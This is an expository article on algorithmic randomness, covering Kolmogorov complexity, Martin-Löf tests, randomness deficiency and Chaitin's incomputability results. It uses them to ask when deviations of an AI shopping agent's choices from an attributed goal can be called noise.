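# Algorithmic randomness and whether deviations from an attributed AI goal are noise

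## Goal attributions, residuals and three meanings of noise

Algorithmic randomness is the branch of mathematics that defines what it means for a single string of symbols to have no pattern. Probability theory alone cannot supply such a definition, because a hundred heads in a row is as likely as any other particular sequence of a hundred fair coin tosses. The field's central measure is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently laid the field's foundations in the 1960s.

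The theory is useful wherever someone dismisses part of a body of data as noise. People who study AI systems often do this when they infer a goal from a system's behaviour and then find that some of the behaviour does not fit it. But "noise" can mean several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### From a goal to a residual

People attribute goals to AI systems mostly for practical reasons. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) explains that an observer who knows that an agent behaves as if it had a certain goal can make reasonable predictions about what it will do in untested situations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that an observer may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. He called this way of looking at a system the intentional stance, and *Math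 for AI safety* (2026) describes it as increasingly useful for AI agents.

Some researchers look for goals in a system's internal states, and others infer them from its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts these mechanistic and behavioural approaches and finds technical and conceptual problems in both. The evidence in the behavioural approach is a behaviour record, which lists the system's observed choices as a string of symbols. In this approach, a goal attribution is a hypothesis that the system pursues a stated goal, and the hypothesis must be precise enough to predict those choices.

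A goal predicts behaviour only when combined with a rule for choosing and a noise model, which is a probability distribution over how often and where choices depart from the rule. For the goal "It wants to spend little", the rule could be to compare two prices and take the lower. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) is unusually open about its assumptions. It infers an agent's goal from its route by assuming that the agent follows a "noisily near-shortest path", and it concedes that strongly irrational routing would break the link between intention and behaviour. Without a noise model, a single expensive purchase refutes the attribution, because the attribution gave that purchase probability zero. Classical inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for inferring goals from behaviour, had this weakness because it assumed optimal behaviour. *A Behavioural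 and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) credits later maximum-entropy methods with relaxing that assumption by modelling behaviour as partly random.

Noise models differ in where they predict deviations from a goal. *Agents and Devices* (2018) uses a constant error rate, so the agent takes a best action except in a fixed share of cases, regardless of how much worse the alternatives are. Under the more common softmax rule, the probability of an option grows exponentially with its utility. With two options, the better one has probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap in utility between them, so errors are most frequent when the options are nearly tied. Two observers who use different noise models can therefore agree on the goal and the number of deviations but disagree about which deviations need explaining.

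They can also disagree about what counts as noise. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models an AI buyer that chooses by a softmax rule. The buyer's utility for a product is 0.15 times its quality, minus 0.30 times its price, plus a term for biases such as the product's position on the page. The position effects come to 1.30, against a range of about 0.15 for quality and price together. A modeller who left out position would have to treat most of what drives the buyer as noise. Elhadad's *GRAIL* (2026) gives some idea of how much such an omission can matter. Its method learns from demonstrations how an actor really behaves under each candidate goal, whereas existing methods typically assume optimal behaviour. When the behaviour was systematically biased, the method raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by more than 0.5.

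Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices, each between two products. An observer proposes that it picks the cheaper one, and this attribution correctly predicts 900 of the choices. The observer records each choice as 1 if the agent took the product on the left and 0 if it took the one on the right, and writes the predictions in the same way. The residual is a third string, with 0 wherever the first two agree and 1 wherever they differ. If the first six predictions are 100110 and the first six choices are 101110, the residual begins 001000. The full residual has 1,000 bits, of which 100 are ones. Anyone who has the predictions and the residual can rebuild the record of choices exactly.

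These figures are made up, but real shopping agents have come close to them. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues had 17 language models choose between pairs of products in a simulated online shop, over more than 80,000 trials. They measured how much likelier an agent was to pick a product when it was the cheaper of the pair. For an agent that picks the cheaper product 90 per cent of the time and the dearer one 10 per cent, this price effect is 80 percentage points. When the two products had equal customer ratings, the effect was 75.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 83.3 for its o3, both 2025 models. In the same condition, a nudge such as a line calling one product a best seller shifted o3's choices by 18.7 points. So at least some of the o3 choices that a goal of buying cheaply doesn't explain depend on the text on the page. *What Is Your AI Agent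 Buying?* (2025) fits a statistical choice model to three shopping agents and estimates that a product's position also affects how often it is chosen, by an amount that varies from model to model.

### Measuring a string in bits

One way to measure how much there is to explain in a residual is to count the bits needed to write it down. A code is an agreed rule for turning messages into strings of bits and back, and the code length of a message is the number of bits in its string. If a code treats N possibilities alike, picking out one of them takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of two takes one bit and picking one of 1,024 takes ten.

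Suppose sender and receiver both know that the residual has 1,000 places and 100 ones. They can list every such string in alphabetical order, and the sender need only transmit the position of the right one in the list. The number of strings on the list is

C(1000, 100) = 1000! / (100! × 900!) ≈ 6.4 × 10¹³⁹,

and its logarithm to base 2 is about 464. Naming the residual in this way takes about 464 bits, where copying it out takes 1,000.

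A noise model also yields a code. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the standard correspondence, in which a string with probability P under a distribution can have a codeword of −log₂ P bits, rounded up. If the distribution is correct, no code is appreciably shorter on average. If each choice deviates independently with probability 0.1, each deviation takes 3.32 bits and each conforming choice 0.15, which makes 332 + 137 = 469 bits for the whole residual. This is a few bits more than a code for residuals with exactly 100 ones would need, because this code also has to allow for residuals with any other number of ones.

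*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of calculation to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. Its example is a mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best softmax model of a cheese-seeking mouse predicts its moves better than a coin toss does by 0.19 nats (0.28 bits) per move. The same calculation for the shopping agent gives 0.53 bits per choice, or 531 bits over the record (1,000 minus 469). This total leaves out the bits needed to state the attribution itself, which also count when comparing rival attributions.

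None of these figures depends on where the 100 ones are. A residual with a one at every tenth place takes 464 bits with the list and 469 with the noise model, the same as a residual with its ones scattered irregularly, even though a person could describe the regular pattern in half a sentence. Kolmogorov complexity reflects this difference.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A program here is a finite string of bits, written in a fixed programming language called the description language. This language must be universal, meaning that it can express any computation, as nearly all ordinary programming languages can.

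Grünwald and Vitányi use a run of 10,000 ones as their simple case. A program can print it by looping 10,000 times and printing a 1 each time. The number 10,000 takes about 14 bits to write and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so a longer run would barely lengthen the program. A string of coin tosses almost always lacks such a short program, as counting shows. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program that saves more than k bits. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance that a program could shorten the resulting string by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. For nearly all the other strings, the shortest program does little more than contain the string and print it.

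This also explains the puzzle about the hundred heads. *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2015) compares 100 bits from a table of random digits with 100 zeros. A fair coin gives both strings probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but almost everyone would accept the coin as an explanation of the digits and reject it for the zeros. The shortest program that prints the zeros is far shorter than the 100 bits the coin model uses to encode them. The difference between these two lengths, called the randomness deficiency, measures how badly the model fits the string.

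The complexity of the shopping agent's residual could lie almost anywhere between the extremes. It cannot be much above 464 bits, since a program that prints the string needs to contain only the string's position in the list, the numbers 1,000 and 100, and some fixed code for unpacking them. It would be far lower if the 100 ones all came first and the 900 zeros after them, because a very short program could print that string.

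### Three things the word can mean

Suppose the observer looks at the 100 deviations and makes the noise claim that the residual has no pattern worth explaining. This wording combines the idea that the residual has no pattern with the idea that it is not worth explaining. People who make this claim usually also assume that the deviations came about by chance.

Deviations are produced by chance if the agent, at the moment of choosing, could have gone either way with some probability. This is natural to suspect of language models, which often choose their words by weighted random sampling. Lack of pattern is a property of the string of deviations, regardless of the process that produced it. Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, distinguishes the two as random processes and random products, and warns that neither can define the other.

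Whether something is irrelevant depends on who is asking. In *There Is "Noise," and Noise*, Montuschi (2017) gives the example of a loud conversation, which is noise to someone trying to read philosophy but not to the people talking. McAllister (1997) takes this idea much further in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*. He points out that any data set is the sum of a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways, and concludes that investigators simply stipulate which pattern counts. He is right about the splits, but his conclusion is stronger than it needs to be, because some splits give a much shorter description of the data than others. Once the description language is fixed, the investigator does not decide which ones do. Montuschi does not accept that noise is wholly relative either, and treats random fluctuations inside living cells as noise in their own right.

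Each of these properties can occur without the others. A chance process can produce a highly ordered result, as when a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row. That is very unlikely, but *Chance versus Randomness*, an encyclopedia entry, gives an everyday example. If rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, each day's weather can be a matter of chance and the record will still show wet and dry spells. A shopping agent whose slips made further slips more likely would leave a similar residual. A haphazard result can also arise without chance. The entry describes a researcher who samples people's incomes by choosing everyone whose minute of birth ends in 7, which involves no lottery but still gives a sample that is haphazard with respect to income.

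Suppose, in a case like the researcher's, that the agent takes the more expensive product exactly when it has a best-seller badge, and that the shop has put badges on 100 of the more expensive products with no pattern. The agent's choices then involve no chance, but describing the residual without reference to the badges may still take all 464 bits.

Being due to chance is also different from being irrelevant. Montuschi reports the example of some bacteria that have genetic switches that respond to random cues, so that part of a population lies dormant while the rest is active. An antibiotic kills many of the active cells, and the dormant ones continue the infection. For a doctor who wants to know why the infection came back, the chance event is the explanation. Conversely, the daily rise and fall of temperature has little to do with chance, but a climatologist who studies the yearly cycle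 will average it out.

That daily cycle is also a pattern that somebody has good reason to ignore. Disorder can also matter, because even if the 100 deviations have no pattern, the shopper who pays the agent's bills has still overpaid 100 times. Sometimes the disorder is the object of study. *Noise in the World* (Bogen 2010) discusses how the neuroscientist György Buzsáki drew conclusions about brain function by analysing the noise in electrical recordings, without trying to extract a signal from it.

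How to check a claim that the 100 deviations are noise depends on which meaning is intended. If the claim is that they are due to chance, we can test it by presenting the agent with the same 1,000 pairs again, with everything else held the same. Chance is a poor explanation if the agent deviates on the same 100 pairs every time, and a good one if the deviations fall on different pairs from run to run. If the claim is that the deviations do not matter, no experiment on the agent will settle it, and the person making it has to say what question they are asking.

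The claim that the residual has no pattern is harder to prove. One short description of the residual would refute it, but failing to find one proves much less. Vereshchagin and Shen allow that future scientists may discover regularities even in records of coin tossing that a fair coin now seems to describe perfectly well. "No pattern" must also mean something different here than it does for coin tosses. By the coin-toss standard, the residual already has a pattern because nine-tenths of its bits are zeros. That proportion alone is enough to compress it from 1,000 bits to 464, wherever the ones fall.

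## What it means for a residual to have no pattern

A fair coin is as likely to produce 100 zeros as the 100-bit string that Vereshchagin and Shen took from a table of random digits. Yet only the zeros look wrong, and one explanation is that a short program can print them. A statistician would probably give the more familiar explanation that the zeros fail a test of randomness.

A statistical test specifies a set of outcomes that a fair coin would rarely produce, and rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair if the actual outcome is in that set. For example, the set could be every 100-bit string with fewer than 30 ones or more than 70. A fair coin flipped 100 times produces such a string about three times in 100,000 attempts. The string of zeros is in this set, but the string from the table, which has 51 ones, is not.

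Passing one test is not enough, because the string 0101…01 has exactly 50 ones. A test that counts pairs of neighbouring bits would catch it, and further tests would catch other regularities. But a patternless string can't be defined as one that passes every test, because no string does. For any string, including the one in the table, there is a test that rejects only that string, and the test is valid because a fair coin rarely produces that string. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that infinite sequences have the same problem. Any particular infinite sequence has probability zero, so a test that rejects only that sequence has zero probability of rejecting a random one.

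### Tests that a program can carry out

Per Martin-Löf solved this problem in *The Definition of Random Sequences* (1966) by admitting only effective tests, which are those a computer program can carry out. A program is finite, so it can single out an infinite sequence only if some finite rule generates the sequence. If no such rule exists, the test of not being that sequence is excluded.

For a fair coin, a Martin-Löf test is a program that lists pairs, each made up of a level m (1, 2, 3 and so on) and a finite string x. Listing the pair means that the test rejects, at level m, every sequence that begins with x. The list has to meet two conditions:

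- The test rejects at level m everything that it rejects at level m + 1.
- The sequences that it rejects at level m have a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵐ.

At level 10, for example, a test must reject fewer than one sequence in a thousand. A sequence fails the test if the test rejects it at every level. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it fails no such test.

Nearly all sequences are like this. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009) report in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* that Martin-Löf took from Émile Borel's work the idea that a random sequence should avoid every property of probability zero. No sequence can avoid all of them, because being exactly that sequence is itself a property of probability zero. But there are only countably many programs, and so only countably many effective tests. The set of sequences that fail a given test has probability zero, and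 so does the union of countably many such sets. A fair coin tossed forever therefore produces a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability one.

Martin-Löf also constructed a single universal test, which a sequence fails if it fails any other test. A program can list all the tests if it cuts off any candidate that is about to break the conditions. The universal test rejects at level m whatever test 1 rejects at level m + 1, whatever test 2 rejects at level m + 2, and so on. The total probability of these rejections is at most 2⁻ᵐ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵐ⁻² + …, which adds up to 2⁻ᵐ, so the universal test satisfies the conditions too.

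The drawback is a shift in level, which is larger for tests further down the list. This shift resolves the finite case. A program can easily contain 100 bits, so a test that rejects only the string from the table is effective. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ such tests, one for each 100-bit string, and at most 100 of them can be among the first 100 on the list. Almost all of them are so far down the list that the shift cancels the rejection completely.

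### Compression and betting

The universal test for finite strings measures how far a program can compress a string. If some test rejects a string of n bits at level m, the string is one of at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ strings of that length that the test rejects at that level. A program can reproduce the string from the test and the string's position among them, and the position takes only n − m bits. So a string that fails a test at level m can be compressed by about m bits.

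Conversely, every compressible string fails some effective test. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ strings have a program shorter than n − m bits, and a computer can list them by running all the short programs in parallel. "Compressible by more than m bits" is therefore an effective test. Martin-Löf proved that the highest level at which the universal test rejects a string differs by at most a constant from the number of bits by which the string can be compressed.

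A fair coin tossed 1,000 times gives 600 or more heads with probability 2⁻³²·⁸, or about once in seven billion runs. A test for too many heads therefore rejects a string of 1,000 tosses with 600 heads at level 32, so a program can save about 32 bits in describing the string, minus the bits needed to state the test.

Infinite sequences have a matching definition. As Finzi and colleagues state it, a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when there is a constant c such that, for every n, the shortest program for its first n bits has at least n − c bits. The definition works only if programs are self-delimiting, meaning each program marks its own end. Martin-Löf first tried a similar definition without that requirement and found that no sequence satisfied it.

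The reason is that every sequence has beginnings that can be compressed by as many bits as one likes. If the first few bits are read as a number N, a program that contains only the next N bits can also recover those first bits, by counting its own length. A self-delimiting program gains nothing from this method, because it must use extra bits to mark where it ends. Leonid Levin introduced the measurement of complexity by the length of self-delimiting programs in the 1970s, and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently.

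A further definition uses betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each bit before seeing it, at fair odds, without ever staking more than they have. If m(x) is the gambler's capital after the bits x, fair odds on a fair coin mean that

m(x) = ½ m(x0) + ½ m(x1),

where x0 and x1 are x followed by a 0 and by a 1. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved around 1970 that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no strategy makes the capital grow without limit. The only strategies that count are those whose capital a program can approximate from below.

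Betting and compression are closely related. Bienvenu and colleagues explain that a gambler's capital always equals q(x)/p(x), where p is the probability distribution that sets the odds and q is the distribution that describes how the gambler bets. The base-2 logarithm of the capital is therefore the number of bits saved by encoding x with q instead of p.

Suppose a bookmaker takes bets on the shopping agent's residual, in which 100 of 1,000 choices depart from the goal of buying the cheaper product. The bookmaker sets the odds using a noise model in which each choice deviates independently with probability 0.1. A winning bet returns 10 times the stake if it was on a deviation and 1/0.9 times the stake if it was on a conforming choice. If every tenth choice deviates, a gambler who knows this can bet everything on the correct outcome each time. Each block of ten choices then multiplies the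 gambler's capital by 10 × (1/0.9)⁹, or about 25.8. After 1,000 choices, a gambler who started with one unit has about 2⁴⁶⁹. The exponent, 469, is the residual's code length in bits under that noise model.

The idea of excluding successful gamblers predates the theory of computation. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that a sequence is random if the frequency of ones settles to a limit and no rule for selecting terms in advance can change that limit. Jean Ville showed in the 1930s that this definition is too weak. For any countable set of selection rules, some sequence satisfies all of them even though its frequency of ones approaches one half only from above, whereas a real coin's frequency would keep crossing one half. Ville fixed this by letting the gambler vary the size of the bets as well as choose when to bet.

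Schnorr found the betting version of Martin-Löf's definition but was still not satisfied with it. The definition only requires that a program can approximate the gambler's capital from below, and Schnorr thought a program should be able to compute it to any desired precision. That requirement allows fewer strategies, so more sequences count as random. *Patterns and Probabilities*, a dissertation by Zaffora Blando (2020), describes a hierarchy of such definitions, which differ in what they allow the tests to do.

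The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness* defends Martin-Löf's definition of randomness over Schnorr's on two grounds. Schnorr's definition has no universal test, and some sequences that count as random under it are vulnerable to a von Mises-style selection rule. The second objection seems more serious, since a gambler could exploit such a sequence. But the dispute doesn't affect the shopping agent, because the definitions differ only on infinite sequences.

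### Randomness deficiency

None of these definitions of an infinite random sequence constrains a finite record. A Martin-Löf random sequence with a million zeros added to the front is still Martin-Löf random, only with a larger constant c. Any 1,000-bit residual is the beginning of some random sequences and of some that are not random, such as the one that continues with zeros forever. Kolmogorov made a related complaint about von Mises in 1963, writing that limiting frequencies do nothing to justify applying probability to practical problems, where the number of trials is always finite.

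For a finite string, lack of pattern has to be a matter of degree. The randomness deficiency of a string x with respect to a noise model P is

d(x|P) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P).

The first term is the code length that the noise model assigns to x. The second is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x given a description of P as input. The deficiency can't fall far below zero, because a program can always use the noise model's own code. A deficiency near zero means no program describes x much more briefly than that code.

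Suppose the noise model for the shopping agent gives equal probability to every 1,000-bit string with exactly 100 ones. Each string then has a code length of about 464 bits. If every tenth choice deviates, and a program for that rule takes 30 bits, the deficiency is about 464 − 30 = 434 bits. (It would be about 439 bits if the noise model instead treated deviations as independent, with a rate of 0.1.) The 30-bit length is an assumption about the description language, but a 90-bit program would still leave a deficiency of about 374 bits.

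A deficiency of this size is strong evidence against the noise model, and a short calculation shows how strong. Imagine feeding coin tosses to a computer in place of a program. A particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Since the programs are self-delimiting, no program is the beginning of another, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. Counting only the shortest program for each string gives

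Σₓ 2^(−K(x|P)) ≤ 1.

If we draw x from P, the average value of 2^d(x|P) is at most 1. This is because, by the definition of d, each string contributes P(x) × 2^(−log₂ P(x) − K(x|P)) = 2^(−K(x|P)) to the average, and these terms sum to at most 1. Since 2^d(x|P) is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds 2ᶜ, and so the deficiency exceeds c, with probability at most 2⁻ᶜ.

If the noise model were correct, a deficiency above 10 bits would occur in fewer than one in a thousand records, and a deficiency of 434 bits in at most about one in 10¹³⁰.

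This bound holds even if the observer found the pattern only after looking at the data. Searching after the fact is usually a serious problem, since anyone who tries enough patterns will eventually find one that fits. Randomness deficiency accounts for the search by subtracting the length of the pattern's description from the compression the pattern achieves.

Suppose 60 of the 100 deviations fall on even-numbered choices and 40 on odd-numbered ones, a split that is just about significant at the 5 per cent level in a conventional test. There are C(500, 60) × C(500, 40) residuals with that split, and picking one of them takes about 457.6 bits, nearly 7 fewer than the original 464. But naming the split also takes nearly 7 bits, because there are 101 possible splits, from 0 and 100 to 100 and 0. The program must also specify that the split is between even and odd, so the uneven split adds nothing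 to the deficiency. If all 100 deviations fell on even-numbered choices, the description would be about 108 bits shorter, which is far more than the number of bits needed to state the rule.

Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, prove that no other effective misfit score does much better than the randomness deficiency. Any score that a program can approximate from below, and that satisfies the same condition on its average, can exceed the deficiency by at most a constant that does not depend on the string or the noise model. So the deficiency is the finite counterpart of the universal test. The drawback is that the deficiency depends on K, which no program can compute.

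### Pi and Omega

The digits of pi and a number called Omega show how far these definitions can depart from the everyday idea of a pattern.

Pi is not Martin-Löf random, although its binary digits look about as irregular as the string from the random table. Pi is computable, so a fixed program can print its first n bits given only n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits to write. The deficiency of those n bits with respect to a fair coin therefore grows almost as fast as n. Pi fails the test that, at level m, rejects every sequence whose first m bits match pi's. This test is effective because a program can compute those bits.

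A shopping agent might take the more expensive product whenever the next decimal digit of pi is an 8. About a tenth of its choices would deviate, and an observer who counted deviations, looked for clusters and compared odd-numbered choices with even-numbered ones would probably find no pattern. Over a million choices, encoding the deviations under the noise model would take about 469,000 bits, while a program that computes pi and marks the eights might take a few hundred or a few thousand. The deficiency would be very large, but an observer with limited computing power might never discover it. Over 1,000 choices the result is less clear, because the program might be as long as the 469-bit code it replaces.

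Chaitin's Omega, by contrast, is the probability that a universal computer eventually halts when it runs coin tosses as its program. It equals the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all the self-delimiting programs that halt, where k is the program's length in bits. Once the programming language is fixed, Omega has one exact value, which doesn't depend on chance. Zaffora Blando nevertheless presents its binary digits as arguably the best-known example of a Martin-Löf random sequence.

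The first n bits of Omega have no program much shorter than n bits. To prove this, suppose we are given those bits. We run all programs side by side and add 2⁻ᵏ to a running total each time a program of k bits halts, stopping when the total reaches the number that the n bits represent. No program of n bits or fewer can halt after that point, because it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Omega. Every string with a program of at most n bits has therefore already appeared as output, so the first string that has not appeared needs a program of more than n bits. But we can print that string from the first n bits of Omega and a fixed set of instructions. If those n bits had a program much shorter than n bits, that program and the instructions together would print the string in n bits or fewer, which is a contradiction.

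The running total in this proof approaches Omega from below, but nobody can tell in general which digits have stopped changing, because a very slow program may still halt and alter them. Omega can therefore be defined in one sentence even though no program prints its digits. In this theory, a string has a pattern only if a short program prints it, so having a short definition doesn't guarantee that a string has a pattern.

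### Random with respect to which noise model

Randomness always depends on a probability distribution. The fair coin is the simplest case, and Martin-Löf extended his tests to every computable distribution. Zaffora Blando notes that a sequence that is random for a fair coin is not random for any computable biased coin. A test that counts the ones separates them. Likewise, the shopping agent's residual might have a deficiency near zero with respect to the noise model with 100 ones in 1,000 places, but its deficiency with respect to a fair coin would still be more than 500 bits because it has so few ones.

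People who call deviations noise often have no exact rate in mind, and Martin-Löf's paper includes a definition that suits them. He observed that nobody has reason to assume that a real coin's bias is a computable number, so he looked for a definition that does not mention the bias. It requires only that the ones fall in random places, given how many there are. For a string of n bits with s ones, this means that the shortest program that outputs the string, given n and s, has a length close to log₂ C(n, s). For the residual, that is again 464 bits.

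Martin-Löf proved two consequences of this requirement. In any infinite sequence that satisfies the corresponding condition, the frequency of ones must settle to a limit, which von Mises had to assume as an axiom. In a finite string that meets the requirement, the first bit must be a zero if ones are very rare. Suppose an agent deviates once in 1,000 choices, on the first choice. The noise model gives each of the 1,000 positions the same probability, so it takes about 10 bits to encode the deviation's position, but "the first" has a shorter description than most positions. This pattern is slight, and the fixed overhead of a real programming language could easily hide it.

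Even with the number of deviations fixed, whether a residual has a pattern can depend on the noise model's other assumptions. Suppose that 80 of the agent's 100 deviations occur in the first 200 choices and the other 20 in the remaining 800. Picking out one residual of this kind takes about 321 bits, 143 fewer than when only the total number of deviations is known. If stating the numbers and the rule takes 30 bits, the deficiency is still about 113 bits, which is overwhelming evidence against a constant rate of error. But an observer who expected the agent to improve with practice might have proposed a noise model with an error rate of 40 per cent for the first 200 choices and 2.5 per cent afterwards. With respect to that model, which already includes the pattern, the same residual can have a deficiency near zero.

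So an observer who says that the deviations have no pattern must also say which noise model they mean. When they chose it matters too, because anyone who picks the noise model after seeing the residual can always reduce the deficiency to about zero by picking the distribution that gives this exact residual probability 1. Vereshchagin and Shen consider doing this for their 100 bits from the random table, but they reject it because a model that contains the whole string is as complex as the string it is supposed to explain.

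## Why no procedure can certify that a residual has no pattern

The randomness deficiency of the shopping agent's residual would show whether the residual has a pattern, but calculating it requires the length of the residual's shortest program, and no general method can find such lengths. The proof is short, and a variant of it shows that there are also limits on what mathematicians can prove.

### No program computes Kolmogorov complexity

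Suppose somebody has written a program that computes the Kolmogorov complexity of any string, and that this program is 10,000 bits long. A programmer could build it into a second program with these steps:

1. Go through all strings in order, starting with the shortest.
2. Compute the complexity of each one.
3. Print the first string whose complexity is greater than m, then halt.

The search always succeeds, because only finitely many programs have at most m bits, and therefore only finitely many strings have a complexity of at most m.

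The second program contains the first one, which is 10,000 bits long, along with some instructions for the search and the number m. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 bits and m is a million, which takes about 40 bits to write in a form that marks its own end. The second program is then about 11,040 bits long. But it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. So the first program can't exist.

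A longer program would do no better. In Grünwald and Vitányi's general argument, the second program needs about 2 log₂ m + c bits, where c is the length of everything in the program except m. But any program that prints the same output needs at least m bits. So m must be at most 2 log₂ m + c, which is false for large enough m, whatever c is.

Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, describes this proof as a formal version of the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words". That phrase seems to define the number in twelve words. Shen also proves a stronger result about programs that give only lower bounds on complexity, and only for some strings, running forever on the rest. If such a program's bounds are always correct, there is a fixed number that none of them exceeds. Otherwise a search could run the program on all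 strings in parallel until it produced a bound above m, and the same contradiction would follow.

This limit applies even to a program that may leave any number of strings undecided. Suppose the program reads strings of coin tosses and approves some of them, never wrongly, as having a randomness deficiency below 20 bits. Approving an n-bit string gives a lower bound of about n − 20 on its complexity, so the program can approve only finitely many strings, even though at every length more than 999,999 strings in a million have a deficiency that low.

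### Chaitin's theorem

No program can determine in general whether a string has no pattern, and *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) showed that proving it case by case also fails, at least for strings above a certain complexity.

The theorem applies to formal theories, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a program can check whether a proof is correct. The standard example is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, whose axioms suffice for nearly all of mathematics. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true.

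A program could generate all possible proofs in order of length, check each one, stop at the first correct proof that some particular string x has a complexity greater than L, and print x. *Surprises in Logic* (Baez, 2016) divides the program's length into the part that generates and checks proofs, the number L, and a little code to join them. Only the second part depends on L, and it grows very slowly as L increases. If everything else took 4,000 bits, the program would be shorter than L bits once L reached about 4,030.

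If the theory contained such a proof, the program would find it and print x. A program shorter than L bits would then print a string that provably needs more than L bits. A sound theory can't prove anything false, so the proof does not exist and the search never ends. Every sound theory of this kind therefore has a threshold L such that it cannot prove that any particular string needs more than L bits.

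Yet nearly all long strings have a complexity above the threshold. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses 5,000 bits as an illustrative threshold for set theory. At most one in 2⁹⁹⁹ of the 6,000-bit strings has a complexity of 5,000 or less, which set theory can prove by counting programs. But it cannot prove that any particular 6,000-bit string has a complexity above 5,000.

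Estimates of L vary widely. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin calculated explicit limits using versions of the programming language LISP designed for the purpose. In one version, axioms that take N bits to state can't prove that any specific string has complexity greater than N + 2,359 bits, and in three others the added constant is 1,127, 994 or 735. A programmer Baez asked guessed that L would be a few thousand bytes, perhaps less, for a reasonable language and ordinary arithmetic. Shen gives a rough upper limit of 100,000 bits for the most natural choices. All of these are upper limits, and the highest complexity a theory can prove for any specific string may be much lower.

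The existence of the threshold L matters more than its exact value. Chaitin treated a theory's complexity, which sets the threshold, as a measure of the theory's power. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports that van Lambalgen, Fallis and Raatikainen heavily criticized this reading. Baez points out that an odd enough choice of programming language or axioms can make L as large or as small as one likes, which is a good reason not to read much into its size.

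### Finding a pattern and ruling one out

Proving that a string has a pattern is much easier. If all the shopping agent's deviations fall on every tenth choice, anyone who notices can write a short program that prints the residual, and a sceptic can check it by running it. Chaitin observed in 1974 that if a string has low complexity, one will eventually discover this by running more and more programs for longer and longer.

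*Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes such a search. The search runs every program shorter than the string x for t steps. If any of them has printed x and halted, the length of the shortest such program is an upper bound on the complexity of x. If none has, the bound is the length of x. The search then repeats with a larger t. The bound never rises, and after finitely many steps it reaches the true complexity and stays there.

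There is no general way to recognize when the search has found the shortest program for x. At any stage, some programs shorter than the best one found so far are still running, and there is no general method for determining whether one of them will print x or they will all run forever. Grünwald and Vitányi quote Barron and Cover's remark, "You know, but you do not know you know", to describe a searcher who has found the shortest program but cannot confirm it.

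Suppose the bound for the shopping agent's residual is 464 bits after a year of searching. The bound would be the same whether the residual had no pattern or a 200-bit program could print it but would take a century to do so.

After a certain point, waiting longer is useless. Vereshchagin and Shen define the busy beaver number BB(n) as the longest running time of any program of at most n bits that eventually halts. After BB(464) steps, every program of up to 464 bits that is still running will run forever, so the bound is final. But busy beaver numbers grow faster than any function a program can compute, so no formula could give the searcher a stopping time.

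### What compressors and test batteries can show

A file compressor such as gzip is a practical version of this search, limited to a few kinds of pattern. Shen notes that the theory of Kolmogorov complexity needs only a decompressor, which turns descriptions back into strings, and has no compression algorithm. A real compressor also has to find the description, and it can easily miss a short one.

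Baez mentions a 2009 animated film of an alien planet that a program of less than 4 kilobytes generates on a Windows XP computer. A full count of the program's size would include some of the operating system and graphics software, though a programmer Baez quotes thinks this would add less than one might expect. No ordinary compressor, given only the film's frames, would come close to recovering a program that small. The program's makers relied on tricks that programmers had developed over decades.

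Compressing a residual can prove that it has a pattern, as long as the observer compares the compressed length with the right baseline. Shrinking the shopping agent's residual from 1,000 bits to 480 shows only that deviations are rare, which the noise model already includes. To count against the noise model, the description and its decompressor must together be well under 464 bits. A record this short usually can't be compressed that far, because the decompressor alone is longer than the record.

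Patterns are easier to detect in longer records. With a million choices and the same rate of deviation, the noise model's code takes about 469,000 bits. Suppose a compressor reduces the residual to 400,000 bits and its decompressor takes 50,000. The total is 19,000 bits below the noise model's code, which is overwhelming evidence of a pattern. If the compressor gets no lower than 470,000, the observer learns only that the residual lacks the kinds of regularity this compressor exploits.

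Grünwald and Vitányi defend compressors as stand-ins for Kolmogorov complexity because many of them come close to the true value for most strings of interest. This is a weak defense for coin tosses, since most strings of coin tosses are incompressible and a program that left every file unchanged would also be nearly right about most of them. An observer checking a residual for a hidden pattern needs to know whether it is one of the compressible exceptions.

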